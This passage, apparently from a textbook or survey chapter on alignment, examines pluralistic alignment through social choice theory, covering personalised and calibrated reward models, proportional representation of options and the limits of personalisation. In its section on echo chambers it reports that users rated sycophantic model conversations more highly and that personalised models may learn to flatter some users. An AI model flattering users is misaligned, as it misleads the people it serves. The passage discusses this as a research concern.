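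None of these studies measured whether people state the same strength of preference weeks apart. A developer could find out cheaply by asking a few hundred annotators to price the same pairs again a month later. If the amounts changed a lot, averaging several answers from each person on the same pair would be better than collecting one answer on many more pairs.

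## When people need not share one answer

A donated kidney can go to only one patient, so people who disagree about how to allocate kidneys still have to share one policy. But two users who prefer explanations of different lengths can each get the length they like. The theorems of Arrow, Gibbard and Satterthwaite concern a single outcome that everybody shares. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* treats alignment as a problem of social choice when an AI's decisions affect more than one person. By that test, many chatbot answers don't require a collective choice, because they affect only the person who asked. RLHF still imposes a collective choice on these answers by training a single policy on everyone's judgments.

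### Three forms of pluralism

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways for a model to serve people with different values. Each drops a different part of what Arrow's theorem assumes.

*Showing the range of reasonable answers.* A model can give every reasonable answer, as a list or in one summary. Sorensen and colleagues call this Overton pluralism, after the political term for the range of views the public finds acceptable. They count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant share of people would agree with it. The developer must decide which answers to include but not which is best, and so doesn't need a full collective ranking. Suppose an answer qualifies if at least a fifth of people accept it. This rule satisfies a form of IIA, because support for other answers doesn't affect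 whether an answer qualifies. The rule can ignore a unanimous preference, since it treats A and B alike when everyone accepts both but prefers A. That does little harm if the response includes A as well.

*Hidden Consensus* (2026) suggests that such cases are common. Three annotators judged the responses to each of 107 prompts, and on 79.4% of prompts at least two of the three accepted more than one response. Two out of three is a lenient threshold, but picking a single winner would still have discarded answers that most of these annotators accepted. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes how to train a single small model to present several views. The main danger is false balance, in which a fringe view gets as much space as a well-supported one.

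Steerable pluralism adapts a model's answers to each user's stated values. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) counts personalisation as a form of it. This approach drops the assumption that one ranking governs everybody's answers, so each user becomes a dictator over only their own answer. Arrow's theorem would still apply if we wanted to rank every possible assignment of answers to users, because these include giving everyone A, everyone B or everyone C. But a developer needs only the best assignment, which gives each person their favourite answer if people care only about their own. Learning that favourite is difficult in practice, and a model given only a user's religion or politics may produce a stereotype.

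A model with distributional pluralism gives each answer as often as the population would. It produces probabilities instead of a ranking, and is the same as random dictatorship if each person has one favourite answer. Such a model is more useful for simulating survey responses than for answering users' questions. If 60% of users want A and 40% want B, a model that matches the split gives a user their favourite only 52% of the time ($0.6^2 + 0.4^2$), while one that always gives A does so 60% of the time. Sorensen and colleagues add that a harmful opinion would appear as often as people hold it, and that somebody has to choose which population to match.

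### How much people disagree about everyday answers

Pluralism is useful only if people want different things. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Community Alignment dataset, which contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For 2,582 of its prompts, at least ten people judged the same responses, so researchers can see how people disagree on a single prompt. In PRISM, by contrast, each prompt has one annotator.

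To measure disagreement more representatively, the researchers also surveyed 15,000 people in the same five countries. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts, such as a request for productivity tips, and chose among four responses. One was the default answer from Meta's Llama 3.3, and the researchers had selected the other three to express different values, such as religious, secular and balanced ones. People chose the default 61% of the time in the United States, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India, so they often preferred another response even on harmless questions. Preferences varied widely within each country but followed a similar pattern in all five, so training one model per country would not resolve much of the disagreement.

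The researchers also placed each person on two scales, one from traditional to secular values and one from an emphasis on security to an emphasis on self-expression. The English answers of 21 language models clustered in the secular, self-expressive corner, which contained only 41% of people's scores. But each person's scores leave out every prompt on which they chose the default, so an average American's position on each scale rests on about three choices. Scores based on so few choices would spread out even if everyone had the same tastes, so the survey is better evidence that models resemble one another than that people's values are far apart.

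### Personalised rewards

Few users make enough comparisons to train a reward model of their own. The 2026 survey by Halpern and colleagues describes methods that get around this by sharing most of the model between users. One approach learns a few reward components $r_1, \dots, r_K$ from everybody's data and gives each user $u$ their own weights:

$$r_u(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{u,k}\, r_k(x,y)$$

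A new user then needs only enough comparisons to estimate $K$ weights, which may be only a handful. Suppose response A scores 2 on the first component and 0 on the second, while B scores 1 and 2. Ann's weights are 0.8 and 0.2, so her reward is 1.6 for A and 1.2 for B. Bob's weights are 0.3 and 0.7, so his reward is 0.6 for A and 1.7 for B. Ann gets A and Bob gets B, and the developer never has to compare Ann's units of reward with Bob's.

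The components are still learned from pooled data. If training produces only five, they will tend to capture the differences that explain the most comparisons and may miss a taste that few people share, in which case someone with that taste cannot express it through any choice of weights.

The responses people are given to compare also limit personalisation. Zhang, Milli and colleagues found that when a model generated four responses independently, the set included one with traditional values only 15% of the time on average. Asking the model to write four responses together, with diverse values, raised this to 60%. They then used an AI judge to simulate annotators who preferred traditional values, and trained a small Llama model on the judge's choices with Direct Preference Optimization. Training on independent responses from one model had no effect, with the trained model beating the original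 on traditional values in 49% of comparisons. Training on responses from 21 models raised this to 56%, and training on the deliberately diverse responses raised it to 81%.

Personalisation may benefit users only slightly. In the PRISM-X study, people rated a model adapted to each user 1.5 points higher on a 100-point scale than one trained on everyone's preferences.

### A small set of rewards

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, propose something between one reward for everybody and one for each user. They train a few reward models, each with a weight, and the weights add up to 1. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for any two responses, the total weight of the rewards that favour the first equals the share of people who prefer it. If 60% of people prefer A to B, rewards with a combined weight of 0.6 should rank A higher.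 Let $p$ be the true share and $\hat p$ the combined weight. The set is $\varepsilon$-calibrated if

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat p(x,y_1,y_2) - p(x,y_1,y_2))^2\big] \le \varepsilon$$

where the average runs over prompts and over pairs of responses from the base model.

A perfectly calibrated set of rewards satisfies a version of each of Arrow's conditions. Such a set exists for every population, since we could give each annotator's own reward an equal weight. Each reward produces a transitive ranking. The total weight on rewards that rank A above B depends only on how people compare those two, and a unanimous preference gets all the weight. No annotator determines the whole mixture. Arrow's theorem doesn't rule this out because the set is a mixture of rankings, and the theorem applies to methods that produce a single ranking.

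Halpern and colleagues prove that the number of rewards needed to keep the average squared error within $\varepsilon$ grows only in proportion to $1/\varepsilon$. If $k$ annotators are drawn at random and their rewards are weighted equally, the expected squared error on a pair where a share $p$ prefers the first response is $p(1-p)/k$, which is at most $1/(4k)$. Some set of 25 rewards therefore has an average squared error of 0.01 or less, or a typical error of about ten percentage points, however large the population. The proof does not give developers a way to find this set, because they never see annotators' full rewards. Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can always find a perfectly calibrated set, even for a single prompt on which the developer knows every share.

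The researchers add rewards one at a time. They fit the first to the shares of annotators who chose each response and each later one to the remaining errors, readjusting the weights as they go. They tested this on four datasets, including MultiPref and HelpSteer2, with up to eight rewards built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. On new prompts, sets of two to four rewards had a lower calibration error than any single reward that sides wholly with one response on each pair. Improvement levelled off at about six rewards. The rewards also ranked new responses in noticeably different orders.

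That benchmark is fairly easy to beat. On a pair where users split 60–40, a reward that sides wholly with the majority has a squared error of 0.16, while an ordinary Bradley–Terry model can represent the split by the size of its reward gap. A set helps later, when training pushes the policy towards high rewards, because the set keeps separate policies that still give the minority's answer.

To match the three forms of pluralism, the developer can show answers from all of these policies, select one using the user's stated preference, or draw one at random according to the weights. Drawing at random can still misrepresent people. Suppose half the population ranks three responses A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A, so the population splits evenly on every pair. Two equally weighted rewards that rank the responses B, A, C and C, A, B also split evenly on every pair, so the set is perfectly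 calibrated. Yet a policy drawn at random favours B, which is nobody's first choice, half the time and C the other half. It never favours A, which half the population likes best. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that pairwise data cannot rule this out and that developers would need rankings or best-of-several choices.

Calibration also treats all disagreement between labels as a difference in preference. If 40% of the labels on a pair are mistakes, the set gives 40% of its weight to rewards that rank the worse answer higher.

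Another theorem shows that developers can remove extreme rewards without losing too much calibration, but a reward counts as extreme only if it disagrees with people more than twice as often as the best possible reward does. In MultiPref, an average of 63% of annotators side with the majority, so even the best reward disagrees with a random annotator at least 37% of the time, and an extreme one would have to disagree more than 74% of the time. A reward that ranked responses at random would not count as extreme, and neither would one that is ordinary on most topics but dangerous on one.

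### Whether personalisation confirms people in their views

A model that learns what each user likes may end up telling them what they already believe. Halpern and colleagues give this as a reason to keep the set of rewards small, since a reward that serves many people can't closely match one person's opinions. This protection is limited, because if five rewards correspond to five political camps, a user who always gets their own camp's answers is still in an echo chamber.

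Evidence is mixed on whether people prefer agreeable responses. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined 3,144 English examples from Community Alignment. The chosen response was more agreeable than a rejected one in 16.5% of comparisons and less agreeable in 15.7%, so annotators barely favoured agreement overall. But some people may like agreement while others like a challenge, with their preferences cancelling out in the average. A personalised model would then learn to flatter those who like agreement. In PRISM-X, by contrast, people rated conversations more highly when the model was more sycophantic.

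A single shared model doesn't solve the problem either, because it exposes everyone to the same leanings. The objection to personalisation seems strong when a model adapts what it says about politics or disputed facts, but weak when it adapts length, tone or technical level, which account for much of the disagreement between annotators. A developer could personalise style while showing everyone the same range of views on contested questions.

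### Representation when only a few options fit

Sometimes a developer can offer several options, such as a few preset personalities or a short list of statements, but not one for every user. Choosing them is like electing a committee, for which the usual standard is proportional representation. *Diverse Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting* (2026) defines its basic form, justified representation. Suppose $n$ people each approve some of the options and there is room for $k$. If at least $n/k$ people approve the same option, at least one of them must approve one of the chosen options.

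In an example with 100 users and three places to fill, 60 users approve A1, A2 and A3, which are slight variations on a concise personality. Another 34 approve only B, and the remaining six approve only C.

| Method | Options chosen | Users with an option they approve |
|---|---|---|
| Most approvals | A1, A2, A3 | 60 |
| Most approvals among users who have nothing yet | A1, B, C | 100 |

A group needs 34 people to have a claim, since $100/3$ is just over 33. B's supporters qualify, so the first list violates justified representation. C's supporters don't qualify, and get their option only because there is a place left over. The second method always satisfies the condition. Unlike the Borda count, it also gives no advantage to near-copies, because A2 and A3 add no new supporters. But the majority loses two variations it would have liked.

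One satisfied member per group is enough because it can be impossible to satisfy every member. Suppose four people must fill two places from three options. One person likes all three options, and each of the others likes a different one. The first person forms a group of two with each of the others, and two people are enough to claim a place. Satisfying every member of all three groups would take three places.

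Justified representation does not prevent false balance. *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (2025) points out that a list containing a statement and its opposite can satisfy this axiom even if nearly everyone agrees with one of the two. The paper therefore requires each statement to represent a number of people proportional to its length. With 100 people and 500 words, a 50-word statement must represent about ten people. A model with Overton pluralism could use the same rule to decide how much space to give each view.

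*Generative Social Choice* (2023) put an earlier version of this idea into practice. A language model read 100 people's written opinions, predicted how far each person would agree with new statements, and wrote statements to suit particular subgroups. The process reduced the opinions to five statements. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) calls this process the only method of drafting group statements that had a provable guarantee of representation. The guarantee depends on how accurately the model predicts what people would accept.

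Annotators usually compare responses instead of approving them. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026) uses local stability, a condition suited to comparisons. A list of $k$ models is locally stable if no group of about $1/k$ of users would all prefer the same missing model to everything on the list. The paper's algorithms come close to satisfying local stability, but they have to choose, as votes come in, which models each user compares.

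Strategic voting also returns, because people share the list even if they don't share an answer. Suppose the list has two places, 72 of 100 users approve A, 38 of those 72 also approve D, and the other 28 users approve only B. The method in the second row of the table chooses A and then B. If the 38 hide their approval of A, the method chooses D and then A, so they get two options they like and B's supporters get none.

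### Where collective choice returns

*Default behaviour.* A model has to answer new users before it knows anything about them. If it can have only one default response to a prompt, justified representation protects only a group that includes everyone, so it gives almost no guidance. A developer could instead divide prompts between groups. If the same 60–40 split occurs on ten prompts, majority rule gives the larger group its preferred response on all ten, while a proportional rule would give the smaller group its preferred response on about four. *Proportional Representation in Temporal Voting with Ranked Preferences* (2026) studies such rules with language models in mind. These rules are hard to design because people who agree on one prompt may disagree on the next, and because rankings don't show which responses people would accept. They also suit people who care about a model's overall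 behaviour better than someone who asks a single question and gets the other group's preferred response.

*Safety limits.* A rule against helping to build weapons would protect nobody if users could turn it off through personalisation. Sorensen and colleagues accept that even a steerable model should refuse to adopt some values, and somebody has to decide which. Arrow's theorem may be less of an obstacle here than elsewhere, because the possible limits on one topic often run along a line from strict to permissive. People's preferences may then be single-peaked, in which case majority vote selects the median person's choice. This no longer works when people vote on limits for several topics as a package, because the packages don't lie on one line.

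*Answers that affect third parties.* A landlord may ask a chatbot to write a threatening letter to a tenant. A model that adapts only to its user is fitted to the landlord's preferences and not the tenant's, although the tenant has more to lose. The same applies when an employer uses a model to screen job applicants. Personalisation cannot settle such cases, because the same output affects the people who disagree.

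*Shared principles.* Developers also need common rules for cases that nobody has foreseen. Collective Constitutional AI, a 2024 project by Saffron Huang and colleagues, used public input to align a language model with a constitution, a list of written principles. People still have to agree on the list and on how to resolve conflicts within it, and proportional representation helps less here than with a list of personalities. If one principle favours respecting users' choices and another favours protecting users from themselves, both camps are represented, but the model still has to put one first when the two conflict.

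Voting on principles can also produce answers that most people oppose. Suppose a model should give frank advice about drug doses if and only if two principles hold: that adults may take risks with their own health, and that the model should believe users who say they are adults. Ann accepts both principles, Bob only the first and Carol only the second. Each principle wins by two votes to one, so the model gives the advice, even though Bob and Carol both want it to refuse. Voting on the answer would avoid this but leave the model without a principle to apply to the next question.
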